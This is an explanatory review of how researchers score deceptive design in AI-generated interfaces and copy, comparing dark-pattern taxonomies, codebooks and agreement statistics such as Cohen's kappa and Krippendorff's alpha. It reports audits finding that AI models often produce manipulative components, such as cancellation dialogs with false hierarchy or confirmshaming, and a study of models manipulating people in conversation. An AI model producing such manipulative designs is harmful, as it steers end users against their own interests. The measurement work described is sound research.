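# Scoring manipulation in AI-generated code, interfaces and text: taxonomies, annotator agreement and benchmarks

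## What is being scored, and what makes a score reliable?

Deceptive design is the use of interface or wording choices that steer people against their own interests or intentions. For example, an AI model might write a dialog for customers who want to cancel their membership of an online shop. Nothing in the dialog is false, and its "Cancel" link works. But the dialog lists the discounts and free delivery that will end, and it puts the link in small pale type beneath a large bright button reading "Keep my benefits".

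Human designers made manipulative screens long before AI models did. Harry Brignull, a design practitioner, named them "dark patterns" in 2010, and in November 2026 the European Commission proposed to ban them, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026). AI models now write web components, application code and copy (a product's text, including its button labels). Researchers want to know how often these artifacts, the finished work a model produces for others to use, are manipulative, and whether one model is worse than another. To find out, someone has to label each artifact, and the labels have to be consistent enough to support the comparison.

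Consistent labels are hard to get even for the dialog, and even from careful annotators, the people who label artifacts by written rules. Suppose two annotators must each decide whether it contains confirmshaming, the practice of shaming users for saying no. The first follows the strict rule in *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which requires the decline option itself to use guilt-inducing language, such as "No thanks, I prefer to stay uninformed". "Cancel" is neutral, so this annotator answers no. The second follows *Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an audit of AI-generated shop components whose confirmshaming group included cancellation screens that only listed the benefits a member would lose. This annotator answers yes. People also disagree about the bright button, because it competes with the link the customer came for,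 but almost every dialog gives one button more weight than the other.

### What the words mean, and whose intentions count

*An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge* (Gray, Teixeira Santos and colleagues, 2024) describes dark patterns as design choices that subvert, impair or distort a user's ability to make autonomous and informed choices, whatever the designer intended. Recital 67 of the EU's Digital Services Act similarly covers practices that distort choice "either on purpose or in effect". No definition is generally accepted, though. Arunesh Mathur and colleagues reviewed the academic, legal and policy definitions in 2021. According to *Dark Haptics* (2025), they found only a family of related considerations: features of the interface, how it influences the user, the designer's role, and the resulting benefits and harms.

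*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion instead offers reasons that the person can examine and reject. Coercion forcibly restricts the person's options, while nudging changes how they are presented. Deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, is a special case of manipulation. By these definitions, the cancellation dialog may manipulate without deceiving anyone, so the "deceptive" in "deceptive design" has to be read loosely.

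The word "deliberately" is harder to apply. Akbulut and colleagues scored conversations in a study where 10,101 participants recorded a belief on a scale from 0 to 100, and those in the experimental groups then discussed the topic with a model for at least five turns. Afterwards they gave their final view and chose whether to act on it, and the researchers compared them with people who had only read information cards. In such a study, the person talking to the model is the one it may harm, and the researchers know what goal they gave the model and can see whether the person's belief changed.

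When a developer asks a model for a cancellation screen, the person affected is a customer who sees it later and never wrote a prompt. Chen and colleagues warn that developers who trust model output without careful review may put deceptive designs into products unintentionally. So it may be that nobody meant to manipulate the customer, and under a definition that requires intent, the screen would not count as manipulative for that reason alone. Definitions that don't require intent can be applied to the screen itself. But the resulting score covers only what Akbulut and colleagues call process harm, the attempt to bypass someone's reasoning, and not outcome harm, the damaging belief or action that may result.

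Some scorers try to recover the missing intent. After labelling 30 components, Chen and colleagues found that appearance alone was not enough to judge them by, and began asking each model how its component looked and why, what would trigger it, and what users could do with it. The last two answers are useful because static code may not show how a component behaves. A sign-up form is harmless if the customer opens it, but coercive if it appears over the shopping cart with no way to close it. The model's stated reason for making a button red is weaker evidence, because it is more text from the same model and the customer will never read it. An annotator who relies on it is scoring the model's commentary along with the dialog.

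### The parts of a scoring scheme

Researchers have to settle six things before they can say how often a model produces deceptive designs. The unit of analysis is whatever receives one set of labels. If the unit is the dialog, annotators will miss the three further screens that may lie behind the "Cancel" link. The taxonomy is the list of named kinds of deceptive design and their definitions, and there are several competing ones. The codebook contains the working rules for when a label applies, which is what the two annotators above disagreed about. Menzner and Leidner (2026) advise in *Multi-Label Agreement* that the codebook should describe each class clearly, with examples and counterexamples, and they expect writing it to take several rounds of trial labelling.

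The annotators come next, followed by the rule for combining their labels and the final score. The last two can also change the result. If one annotator in three marks the dialog for confirmshaming, it counts as deceptive under a rule that requires one vote but clean under a rule that requires two. In Chen and colleagues' first study, 55.8% of components had at least one deceptive design and 30.6% had two or more, so the final score depends on which share is used.

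*On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) applies the same taxonomy to the steps Californians follow to ask data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, for a copy of their data.

| Part of the scheme | Chen and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | One shop component, with the model's answers about it | The whole request process on one broker's website, up to submission |
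| Taxonomy | Gray and colleagues' ontology | The same ontology; 14 patterns occurred and the evaluation kept eight |
| Codebook | A handbook written after trial labelling | Two steps: does the process violate reasonable expectations, and if so, by what mechanism does it impair the request? |
| Annotators | Four people with interaction design backgrounds, one of whom labelled every round | Two people on 40 websites, then one of them alone on 60 |
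| Combining rule | Keep a pattern if at least two annotators gave it | Discuss until the disagreement is resolved |
| Final score | Share of components with at least one pattern | Each pattern present or absent on each website |

### Reliability, validity and two kinds of error

A score is reliable if repeated or independent scoring of the same artifact gives the same result, and valid if it measures manipulation. If a codebook told annotators to flag every brightly coloured button, they would agree almost perfectly, but their scores would measure brightness rather than manipulation. Menzner and Leidner argue more generally that agreement does not prove annotations valid, though low agreement can expose unclear guidelines. They add that some disagreement is not error, because two people may have good grounds for reading a subjective case differently. The dialog may well be such a case.

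Reliability still comes first in practice, because researchers usually test automated systems against human labels, which serve as the reference labels. A detector is any system that flags deceptive design, and a judge is a detector built by prompting a language model to assign the labels in place of a person. Two numbers describe a detector's errors: sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of clean cases that it leaves unflagged. For example, if 10 of 100 components contain a hidden fee, a detector that flags 8 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 clean ones has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, but more than half of its 17 reports are false. If the reference labels are unstable, these figures are uncertain too, because nobody can be sure which 10 components were the true cases.

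### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious measure of reliability is the percentage of artifacts on which two annotators agree. Its weakness is that people also agree by luck. Two annotators who label at random, each saying "no" 95% of the time, will agree on about 90% of components without having looked at any of them. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two annotators, is

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

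where expected agreement is what chance would produce given how often each annotator says "yes" and "no". A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values are possible.

Suppose two annotators check 100 components for one pattern and agree on 90. In the 10 disagreements, each annotator says "yes" 5 times. If the pattern is common, with 45 joint "yes" and 45 joint "no" labels, each annotator says "yes" 50 times in total. Expected agreement is then 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. If the pattern is rare, with 2 joint "yes" and 88 joint "no" labels, each annotator says "yes" 7 times in total. Expected agreement is then 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.8698, and kappa is 0.0302 / 0.1302, or about 0.23.

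| | Common pattern | Rare pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Both "yes" / both "no" / split | 45 / 45 / 10 | 2 / 88 / 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement | 50% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Agreement on "yes" | 90% | 29% |
| Agreement on "no" | 90% | 95% |

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in real data. Two veterinary examiners judged whether dogs were fit for breeding and agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes. Almost all the dogs passed, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers kept the seven disagreements but rebalanced the table so that passes and failures were about equal, kappa rose to 0.77.

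Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. For deceptive design, the low figure reflects a real problem rather than a quirk of the formula, as the last two rows of the table show. They use a calculation that Kowalska and colleagues recommend reporting. Agreement on "yes" is twice the number of joint "yes" labels divided by all the "yes" labels that the two annotators gave, here 4 out of 14. The annotators agree very well that most components are clean, but hardly at all about which ones are deceptive, which is what the audit is meant to find.

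Still, kappa can be low because a pattern is rare, even when the annotators are no worse at their job. Menzner and Leidner consider two annotators who each get the true label wrong 10% of the time, independently. Their raw agreement is 82% whatever the prevalence, the share of artifacts that contain the pattern. Kappa, however, is 0.64 when half the components contain it, 0.53 at a prevalence of 20% and 0.25 at 5%. The labels are also less useful at 5%, since about two in three of the components that each annotator flags are clean. When models are compared, then, the fewer deceptive designs a model produces, the less reliable the labels on its output will look, even if the same people apply the same codebook.

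When a pattern is rare, kappa also depends on very few artifacts. If one annotator in the second case changes a single "no" to match the other's "yes", kappa rises from 0.23 to 0.35. The same change in the first case raises it from 0.80 to 0.82. Sun and colleagues dropped six of their 14 patterns from the evaluation because each appeared fewer than 20 times, which is prudent but leaves the rare patterns unmeasured.

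Other coefficients do not solve the problem. One common alternative fixes expected agreement at 50% and would put both of the earlier cases at 0.80. Another, Gwet's AC1, would put the rare case at 0.89. But in Menzner and Leidner's simulations, annotators who ignored the items and labelled at random, with a prevalence of 20%, still had an average AC1 of 0.53. In their worked example, three people labelled four news sentences for 31 kinds of bias, and their agreement was 0.23, 0.83 or 0.90 depending on the coefficient. Grades such as "substantial" agreement mean little unless the reader knows which coefficient was used and how common the labels were.

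### More annotators and more labels

Cohen's kappa handles two annotators. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups by counting the pairs of annotators who agree. If two of three annotators say that the dialog contains confirmshaming, only one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that item is one third. The observed agreement is the average over all items. Fleiss calculated the expected agreement from everyone's pooled labels. If 30% of all decisions were "yes", two decisions drawn at random would match with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. The observed and expected agreement then go into the same formula as for Cohen's kappa.

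Both kappas assume that each annotator puts each item into exactly one category, a limit that Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, set out to remove. The dialog does not respect it, since an annotator may want to mark both the line about lost benefits and the oversized button. One way out is to treat every pattern as its own yes-or-no question, as Sun and colleagues did. The other is to compare whole sets of labels with Krippendorff's alpha, which starts from disagreement:

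alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between the labels that different annotators gave the same item. Expected disagreement is the average distance between labels drawn from the whole pool, regardless of item. The researcher chooses how to measure distance, and Chen and colleagues chose Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of the two annotators' combined labels that both of them gave. If one annotator marks both the line about lost benefits (A) and the oversized button (B), and the other marks only A, they share one label out of two, so the distance is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. If A and B were separate yes-or-no questions, the annotators would agree completely on A and disagree completely on B. Hamming distance counts every pattern that both annotators left unmarked as a match, so the same answers would differ on only one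 of the 64 types in Gray and colleagues' ontology, a distance of less than 0.02.

A toy data set shows how far the summaries can drift apart. Two annotators label four components.

| Component | First annotator | Second annotator | Jaccard distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {A, B} | {A} | 0.5 |
| 2 | {A} | {A} | 0 |
| 3 | no labels | no labels | 0 |
| 4 | {B} | {B} | 0 |

(Two empty sets give zero divided by zero, so the researcher has to decide how to count them; here they count as agreement.) The observed disagreement is 0.125. The eight label sets form 28 possible pairs, whose average distance is 0.73, so alpha is 1 − 0.125/0.73, or about 0.83. Cohen's kappa is 1.00 for pattern A and 0.50 for pattern B. A reader who saw only the alpha would not know that the annotators agreed less on B than on A.

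Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, name the choice of distance as a main obstacle to using alpha across different kinds of task. That choice also complicates comparison here. Chen and colleagues report an average alpha of 0.82 with Jaccard distance, which gives partial credit for overlapping sets. Sun and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 on present-or-absent labels, with no partial credit, after their annotators had discussed an earlier batch. The two figures also come from different artifacts with different prevalences, so they can't be compared directly. To find out which team's annotators agreed better, one would have to compute the same coefficient for each pattern from both teams' raw labels.

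## Which taxonomies of deceptive design compete, and where do they differ?

Chen and colleagues and Sun and colleagues used the same taxonomy, but most researchers don't share one. Baroni, Puska and Pereira reviewed 97 computer science papers in *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (2026) and found 126 types of deceptive design, only 26 of which appeared in more than one paper. Almost half the papers had their own definition of deceptive design. So two researchers can score the same artifacts and reach different totals without either making a mistake.

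### What each scheme sorts by

To publicize the problem of deceptive design, Harry Brignull gave the types on his 2010 list memorable names, such as "roach motel" for a service that is easy to join and hard to leave. In deceptive.design's *Types of deceptive pattern* he calls the list a "rallying cry to action" and says it was never a rigorous classification. The list settled at 12 types in 2018, and Brignull replaced it with a list of 16 in 2023. Neither version has a hierarchy. The 2023 list puts broad strategies such as obstruction beside specific tricks such as "hard to cancel", so a single screen may fit both labels.

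In 2018 Colin Gray and colleagues classified deceptive designs by the designer's strategy instead. *Integrating Dark Pattern Taxonomies* (Lewis and Vassileva, 2024) describes how Gray's team collected examples for two months, grouped them under Brignull's categories, and then re-sorted them into five strategies: nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. Most later taxonomies reuse these five. But an annotator looking at AI-generated code has to infer the designer's strategy from the screen.

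In 2019, Arunesh Mathur and colleagues analysed about 53,000 product pages from 11,000 shopping websites, found 1,818 instances of deceptive design, and derived from them a taxonomy of 15 types in seven categories. In deceptive.design's *Introducing the Mathur et al. taxonomy*, Brignull explains that he prefers it for his work as an expert witness because it is practical and based on evidence. Because the data came from shopping websites, the types cover shop practices such as low-stock messages and hidden subscriptions, but not nagging or disguised advertisements.

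Two years later Mathur, with Mihir Kshirsagar and Jonathan Mayer, argued in *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) that researchers had described many objectionable designs without settling what made them objectionable. They proposed a set of attributes that cut across the types. An asymmetric design makes one option harder to take than another, a restrictive design removes options, and a covert design hides how it influences the user. Designs may also deceive, hide information, or treat some users worse than others. The cancellation dialog is asymmetric, because the link is harder to see than the button, but it is neither restrictive nor deceptive. Annotators can agree on these attributes even if they can't agree on which type the design belongs to. *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD Recognise and Avoid Dark Patterns on Social Media* (2025) used the attributes to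 test how well participants recognised deceptive design.

Sanju Ahuja and Jyoti Kumar (2022) sort known patterns by how they affect the user's autonomy, under headings such as "lack of options" and "visual bias". Lewis and Vassileva think this scheme generalises better than most because it starts from philosophical accounts of autonomy rather than one industry's habits. It also doesn't depend on bad intent. In a later workshop paper, Ahuja and Kumar (2024) point out that even well-meant persuasion is often in tension with autonomy. But nearly all marketing copy tries to persuade, so annotators still have to decide how much persuasion is too much.

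### The three-level ontology

Regulators also wrote their own lists, often renaming patterns that researchers already knew. The European Data Protection Board, for example, listed "look over there" and "deceptive snugness". Gray and colleagues set out to combine these vocabularies in their 2024 ontology, a taxonomy that also records how its entries relate to one another.

The team began in autumn 2022 with ten lists of deceptive design patterns. Five came from researchers and practitioners: Brignull's, Gray's from 2018, Mathur's from 2019, a privacy list by Bösch and colleagues, and one by the legal scholars Luguri and Strahilevitz. The other five came from the European Data Protection Board, the European Commission, the OECD, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The team copied out every entry, 186 low-level and 59 high-level, and traced which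 lists had borrowed from which. They then clustered entries with matching definitions, even if their names differed. From the clusters, the team found that some patterns were too specific to be strategies but too general to be concrete tricks, so they added a middle, or meso, level.

They placed 233 of the 245 entries. They dropped eight of Bösch's categories that no later list had adopted, and four British entries, such as "feedback", that describe ordinary features of an interface. When Brignull and the Data Protection Board revised their lists in 2023, the total rose to 262 entries, but no new type was needed. This suggests that the ontology covers its sources well, but it is weaker evidence that the ontology covers everything, since Brignull's new entries included several strategies from Gray's 2018 scheme.

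A high-level pattern is a general strategy that limits people's autonomy or free choice. A meso-level pattern is defined by the expectation it subverts. A roach motel, for example, subverts the expectation that leaving will be as easy as joining. The definition of a low-level pattern also specifies which part of the interface carries out the trick and how it affects the user. Gray and colleagues expect automated detection to work best at this level, because the broader patterns need interpretation.

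| High-level strategy | Meso-level patterns, with their low-level patterns in parentheses |
|---|---|
| Sneaking: hiding, disguising or delaying important information | Bait and switch (disguised ads); hiding information (sneak into basket; drip pricing, hidden costs or partitioned pricing; reference pricing); (de)contextualizing cues (conflicting information; information without context) |
| Obstruction: making a task harder than it needs to be | Roach motel (immortal accounts; dead ends); creating barriers (price comparison prevention; intermediate currencies); adding steps (privacy mazes) |
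| Interface interference: privileging some actions over others | Manipulating choice architecture (false hierarchy; visual prominence; bundling; pressured selling); bad defaults; emotional or sensory manipulation (cuteness; positive or negative framing); trick questions; choice overload; hidden information; language inaccessibility (wrong language; complex language); feedforward ambiguity |
| Forced action: requiring an extra step to reach or keep a function | Nagging; forced continuity; forced registration; forced communication or disclosure (privacy Zuckering; friend spam; address book leeching; social pyramid); gamification (pay-to-play; grinding); attention capture (auto-play) |
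| Social engineering: exploiting cognitive biases and social norms | Scarcity and popularity claims (high demand); social proof (low stock; endorsements and testimonials; parasocial pressure); urgency (activity messages; countdown timers; limited time messages); shaming (confirmshaming); personalization |

The table has 5 high-level, 25 meso-level and 34 low-level patterns, which matches the total of 64 in the paper's abstract. In their method section and conclusion, however, Gray and colleagues give a total of 65, with 35 at the low level. The paper is also inconsistent about confirmshaming. Its chart puts the pattern under shaming, as above, but its list of definitions puts it under personalization, the use of personal data to shape what each user sees. Two annotators who agree that a button is confirmshaming could therefore record different meso-level labels.

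Nine of the meso-level patterns, including nagging, forced continuity and bad defaults, have no low-level patterns beneath them. A researcher who counted only low-level labels would therefore miss bad defaults such as a pre-ticked newsletter box.

### The same name with a different test

Even with the patterns in one tree, definitions of the same pattern can differ. In Mathur's 2019 taxonomy, a countdown timer is any timer that tells users a deal will expire. In the ontology, the timer must also be fake, vanish or reset itself. A timer that accurately counts down to the end of a real sale is therefore deceptive under Mathur's definition but not under the ontology's. Lewis and Vassileva take the broader view, at least where the designer means to cause panic, and call such an offer manipulative whether or not the deadline is real.

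This difference matters more for AI-generated components. An annotator can read the code to see whether the timer resets, but there is usually no actual sale to check the deadline against. Low-stock messages raise the same problem. The 2019 definition covers any such message, while the ontology requires the claim to be misleading or false, and a sample page with invented products has no stock to check the claim against.

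The taxonomies also put the same patterns in different categories. Mathur's team files low-stock messages under scarcity and activity messages ("12 people are viewing this") under social proof. The ontology files low-stock messages under social proof and activity messages under urgency. Two studies that found the same messages but used different taxonomies would therefore report different totals for social proof.

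### Have later attempts at unification helped?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns*, present 68 types, four more than their earlier list of 64 (which is a different 64 from Gray's). They note how each type affects users and where it is likely to occur, which could help someone write a codebook, and they checked the taxonomy with industry surveys. But the four existing datasets they examined, with 5,561 instances in total, contain no examples of 38 of the 68 types, so annotators can't use those datasets to practise identifying them.

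Lewis and Vassileva tried to consolidate the existing taxonomies instead of adding more names, complaining of an "endless cycle of splitting and joining" types. They drew the taxonomies as a network in which each pattern links to the patterns it uses. They started from Ahuja and Kumar's scheme, merged near-duplicates, and used an algorithm to find clusters of closely connected patterns. The final version has ten clusters around four main patterns: information hiding, deceptive information, misleading information and forced action. Information hiding had the most incoming links, 27. The merging reduces the number of names, but the clusters are not very stable. The number of clusters often changed between runs, so the researchers ran the algorithm five times and took the most frequent result. They were still finding patterns to merge when they published.

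Shi, Sun and colleagues (2025) designed the taxonomy in *50 Shades of Deceptive Patterns* for use by a detector. It has 21 categories and 33 typical cases. They removed bait and switch because its definition, an action with an undesired result, was too broad. Earlier studies had reported only ten instances, all of which fitted other categories. They also brought back forced enrollment, but only for screens where the user cannot skip the sign-up. Both changes leave annotators less room to disagree. Other categories are still very broad. "Toying with emotion" includes countdown timers, confirmshaming and fake scarcity, which most other taxonomies separate. Four categories cover advertisements in apps, such as having to watch an ad to unlock a feature, and would rarely apply to a checkout page.

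Baroni and colleagues published their catalog in 2026, but their literature search ended in July 2022, before the ontology existed. The catalog sorts 126 types into 11 categories, from "disorientation" with 25 types to "temporal" with three. It is a good record of how far researchers had diverged, and its main purpose is to teach users and designers. It would be awkward to use for scoring AI output, because Baroni and colleagues treat intention as essential and call a bad screen that results from ignorance an anti-pattern.

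The ontology has done more than the other schemes to reduce disagreement, mainly because other teams have adopted it. Besides the two audits already described, *Playful but Persuasive* (2025) used it to study popular mobile apps for children. Its adoption shows that researchers find the vocabulary convenient, but doesn't show that they apply it consistently. Gray and colleagues showed draft definitions to a community of specialists, more than ten of whom commented, and left formal evaluation to later work. New lists also keep appearing. *Dark Patterns in Indian Quick Commerce Apps* (2026) acknowledges the ontology but arranges its patterns around India's 2023 consumer protection guidelines.

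### One dialog under three taxonomies

The cancellation dialog shows how the choice of taxonomy affects a score. The table applies the definitions literally, and its last two rows add features that the dialog might have in a finished shop.

| Feature | Mathur's 2019 taxonomy | Gray and colleagues' ontology | Shi and colleagues' taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pale link under a large bright button | Visual interference | False hierarchy or visual prominence | False hierarchy and hidden information |
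| List of benefits that will end | No label | Perhaps positive or negative framing | Perhaps toying with emotion |
| Three more screens behind the link | Hard to cancel | Roach motel or adding steps, at the meso level only | Roach motel |
| The same offer returns at every visit | No label | Nagging, at the meso level only | Nagging |

All three taxonomies have a label for the link and the button, so the dialog counts as deceptive under each of them, but the number of labels differs. Without the extra features, the dialog gets one label from Mathur's taxonomy, one or two from the ontology, and two or three from Shi and colleagues' taxonomy, where small grey text is a typical case of hidden information. This difference would affect a benchmark that reports the share of artifacts with two or more deceptive designs, but not one that reports the share with at least one.

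The list of benefits is the hardest part to place. Confirmshaming involves shame in Mathur's taxonomy and shame or guilt in the ontology, but a plain list of discounts expresses neither. The nearest alternative in the ontology is framing, which it defines as cues that draw users away from information they need, and the benefits are arguably information they need. Chen and colleagues' confirmshaming group included such lists, perhaps because annotators who sensed pressure had no exact label for it and applied the nearest one.

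The first row also shows how the level of the labels affects agreement. Suppose one annotator marks false hierarchy and the other marks visual prominence. At the low level they share no label, so the Jaccard distance is 1. Both patterns belong to manipulating choice architecture, so at the meso level the distance is 0. A team could improve its reliability by scoring only the meso level, but it could no longer distinguish a faint "Cancel" link from a product bundle whose separate prices the shop doesn't show.

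### What the law classifies

Legislators base their categories on which conduct breaches a duty. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive users, manipulate them, or otherwise distort or impair their free and informed decisions. In *Dark Patterns and the EU Digital Services Act*, Ahuja, Gunawan and colleagues (2026) mapped 59 known patterns onto these three kinds of violation. Because a pattern's name doesn't prove a breach, they also identified eight design factors that help show when a pattern violates autonomy.

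Nothing in the cancellation dialog is false, so a case against it would have to rest on manipulation or impairment. That case would be difficult to make because none of the EU laws that deal with dark patterns defines manipulation, according to *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025). The outcome may also depend on who runs the shop, since Article 25 binds online platforms, such as marketplaces, and a retailer that sells only its own goods may not be one. No research taxonomy makes that distinction. The ban in the EU's AI Act is narrower in another way, since Beltrán (2026) describes it as covering subliminal or purposefully manipulative techniques that distort behaviour and cause significant harm.

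California's privacy law defines a dark pattern by its substantial effect on user autonomy, decision-making or choice. This is close to the research definitions, but Chen and colleagues note that the law specifically bars companies from using such designs to obtain consent. Under this rule, a bright "Accept" button could therefore matter legally on a data-sharing form but would not on a cancellation screen.

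The FTC's 2022 report, which is staff guidance, lists types much like those in the academic taxonomies. Many of its labels, such as "baseless countdown timer" and "false low stock message", cover only false claims, which suits an agency that polices unfair and deceptive practices. A timer that counts down to a real deadline falls outside the FTC's label and the ontology's, but inside Mathur's.

These differences matter for law enforcement. Rossi and Parkin (2026), in *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, interviewed nine practitioners who work in or alongside EU regulators. They concluded that enforcement needs solid evidence that a design breaks a legal provision, and that research catalogues of patterns don't supply it. Some patterns do have a direct link to the law. For example, the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that a pre-ticked box, which the ontology classes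 as a bad default, is not valid consent. For most patterns, no court has made such a link, so a high score on a research taxonomy does not measure how many designs are illegal.

### One shared ontology or many lists?

The main argument for a shared ontology is that it lets people compare findings. If one team finds roach motels and another finds products that are "hard to cancel", a reader needs to know whether they found the same thing. Gray and colleagues add that separate lists lead researchers to repeat one another's work, and that regulators who invent new names disconnect their work from existing evidence. A shared ontology would also help researchers compare AI models that generate shops, games and consent forms, because a separate list for each kind of artifact would leave no common scale.

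Brignull's case for specialised lists is that taxonomies serve different purposes, and that the Data Protection Board's list is useful for privacy on social media but less so elsewhere. A general list also gives annotators irrelevant labels, which they can apply by mistake. The ontology's "cuteness", for example, concerns the design of robots and is irrelevant to a checkout page. Sun and colleagues found only 14 of the ontology's patterns on data brokers' websites.

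The two positions can be reconciled, because a short list can keep its links to the larger one. Gray and colleagues demonstrate this with three new patterns proposed in a study of Japanese apps. "Untranslation", which means leaving part of an app in a language its users don't know, extended the existing "wrong language" pattern. Another, "alphabet soup", became a new low-level pattern under language inaccessibility. The method worked less well for a pattern from social media, keeping users entertained for as long as possible, because it fitted partly under attention capture and partly under social engineering, which are in different branches of the tree.

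A list for AI-generated shop components could work the same way. It would omit robots and auto-play, keep the ontology's names for the remaining patterns, and record each pattern's parent. Other researchers could then compare results at the higher levels. The list would still need its own rule for whether an accurate countdown timer counts as deceptive.

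## How consistently do people apply these taxonomies to interfaces?

Two people who use the same taxonomy can still label the same screen differently. *Circumvention by design* (Soe, Nordberg and colleagues, 2020) studied cookie consent notices on 300 news sites. Two researchers independently examined each site and answered yes or no for each of the five strategies in Gray's 2018 scheme, using only the published descriptions. Before any discussion, their answers matched 67% of the time. This appears to be raw agreement, uncorrected for chance. If both researchers answered "yes" at the same rate, it corresponds to a kappa of at most 0.34.

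Soe and colleagues looked for the causes in the annotators' written comments. One cause was overlap between the categories. Sometimes one annotator called a problem obstruction, the other called it interface interference, and both had good arguments. The team's own examples of the two categories are similar. They illustrate obstruction with notices that hide the refusal option behind a link such as "find out more", and interface interference with a notice that hides it behind "learn more". When two annotators put the same problem in different categories, the yes-or-no format records two disagreements, one for each category, even though both annotators saw the problem.

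The 2019 crawl of shopping websites found higher agreement on a narrower task. Software sorted the text of product and checkout pages into 10,277 clusters of similar messages, and one researcher picked out 1,768 that might contain deceptive designs. Two researchers who had studied earlier examples then checked 200 of these clusters and reached a kappa of 0.74 before discussing their disagreements. The kappa measures only whether they flagged the same messages, because the team sorted the messages into types later. It also excludes the clusters that the first researcher had already discarded.

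### What happens after annotators compare notes

The kappa of 0.74 that Sun and colleagues reported was their second measurement. Their two annotators first read the research literature and regulators' guidance, then independently labelled 20 brokers' websites, with a kappa of 0.519. After discussing their disagreements and clarifying the boundary cases, they independently labelled another 20 websites, with a kappa of 0.737. Neither figure includes labels the annotators changed after discussion. With only 20 websites in each batch, some of the rise could be due to luck or an easier second batch.

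Both annotators also worked from one person's narrated screen recording of each process and the accompanying notes, which reviewers of a live website would not have. Clicking on different links therefore could not have caused them to disagree, yet the first kappa was only 0.519. One annotator labelled the last 60 websites alone, so most of the reference labels come from a single annotator.

Chen and colleagues needed more than one attempt to reach good agreement on AI-generated shop components. Their annotators discussed the trial labels in two one-hour meetings before they wrote the handbook. After two rounds of labelling, they still found a high level of disagreement, though they give no figure for it. They then reviewed the components that had caused trouble and refined the definitions. The average alpha of 0.82 covers all six rounds.

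It is unclear how much of that average comes from labels given before discussion. If it includes the original labels from the first two rounds, agreement in the later rounds must have been above 0.82. If the annotators revised those early labels, the average partly reflects consensus reached through discussion. The second study gives clearer evidence because three of the same people labelled 216 new components and again averaged 0.82, though by then they had a lot of shared practice.

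### When annotators have to find the patterns themselves

In *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces*, MohajerAnsari, Aideyan and colleagues (2026) asked 26 members of research labs, with backgrounds in interface design, privacy or car security, to explore simulations of the touchscreen systems in Honda, Volvo, GM and Polestar cars. The annotators had some training and saw example patterns, but they had no fixed codebook, set route or time limit. Each chose which systems to examine, unlike annotators who are given a fixed set of websites or components. Together they reported 65 observations of 17 types, and five annotators found nothing.

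MohajerAnsari and colleagues did not calculate an overall agreement coefficient because the annotators had not labelled a shared list of screens. Instead, they published a table of what each annotator found. Honda's system has the most data, with 18 annotators and 14 types.

| Type found in Honda's system | Annotators who reported it, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Forced consent | 9 |
| Preselection | 5 |
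| Privacy zuckering; confirmshaming; obstruction | 3 each |
| Permission creep; bundling consent | 2 each |
| Roach motel; hidden costs; illusion of control; sneaking; misdirection; illusion of choice; interface interference | 1 each |

The average annotator found fewer than two of the 14 types. If every blank counts as a "no", pairs of annotators agree on 78% of the answers, but Fleiss' kappa is only about 0.07. This kappa is hard to interpret because a blank may mean that the annotator never opened the screen, overlooked the problem, or saw it and thought it acceptable. The table, however, makes the naming look more consistent than it was, because a specialist in car privacy reviewed the labels and assigned a name where an annotator had only described the problem in plain language.

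In *Defending Against the Dark Arts* (Mildner, Freye and colleagues, 2023), six researchers in human-computer interaction looked for deceptive design in Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Twitter, using a list of 69 types drawn from eight papers. Nearly all of them were new to the literature on deceptive design, and they received a one-hour introduction and another hour for questions. Three reviewers examined each app while carrying out ten tasks, such as creating and deleting an account. Together, the reviewers recorded 548 instances, covering 31 of the 69 types.

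Mildner and colleagues report counts rather than an agreement coefficient. The reviewers recorded interface interference 58 times, visual interference 51 times and obstruction 47 times, but never used any of the seven types that came from research on video games. The team concludes that people recognise abstractly described patterns more easily than ones tied to a particular domain. The counts don't quite establish this, because a broad category covers more designs and a pattern from video games may be absent from a social network. Frequent use also doesn't imply consistent use. A broad definition makes it easier to find a label that fits, but less certain that someone else will choose the same one, and Soe's annotators confused interface interference and obstruction with each other.

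The combined list also contained near-duplicates, such as interface interference and visual interference. Reviewers gave at least one of these labels to 59 instances and both to 50. Repeated names caused further confusion. Confirmshaming had the same definition both times, so reviewers could not tell which entry to use, while privacy zuckering and bait and switch each had two different definitions. Gray and colleagues' ontology removes many such duplicates.

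### Do planted patterns make agreement look better than it is?

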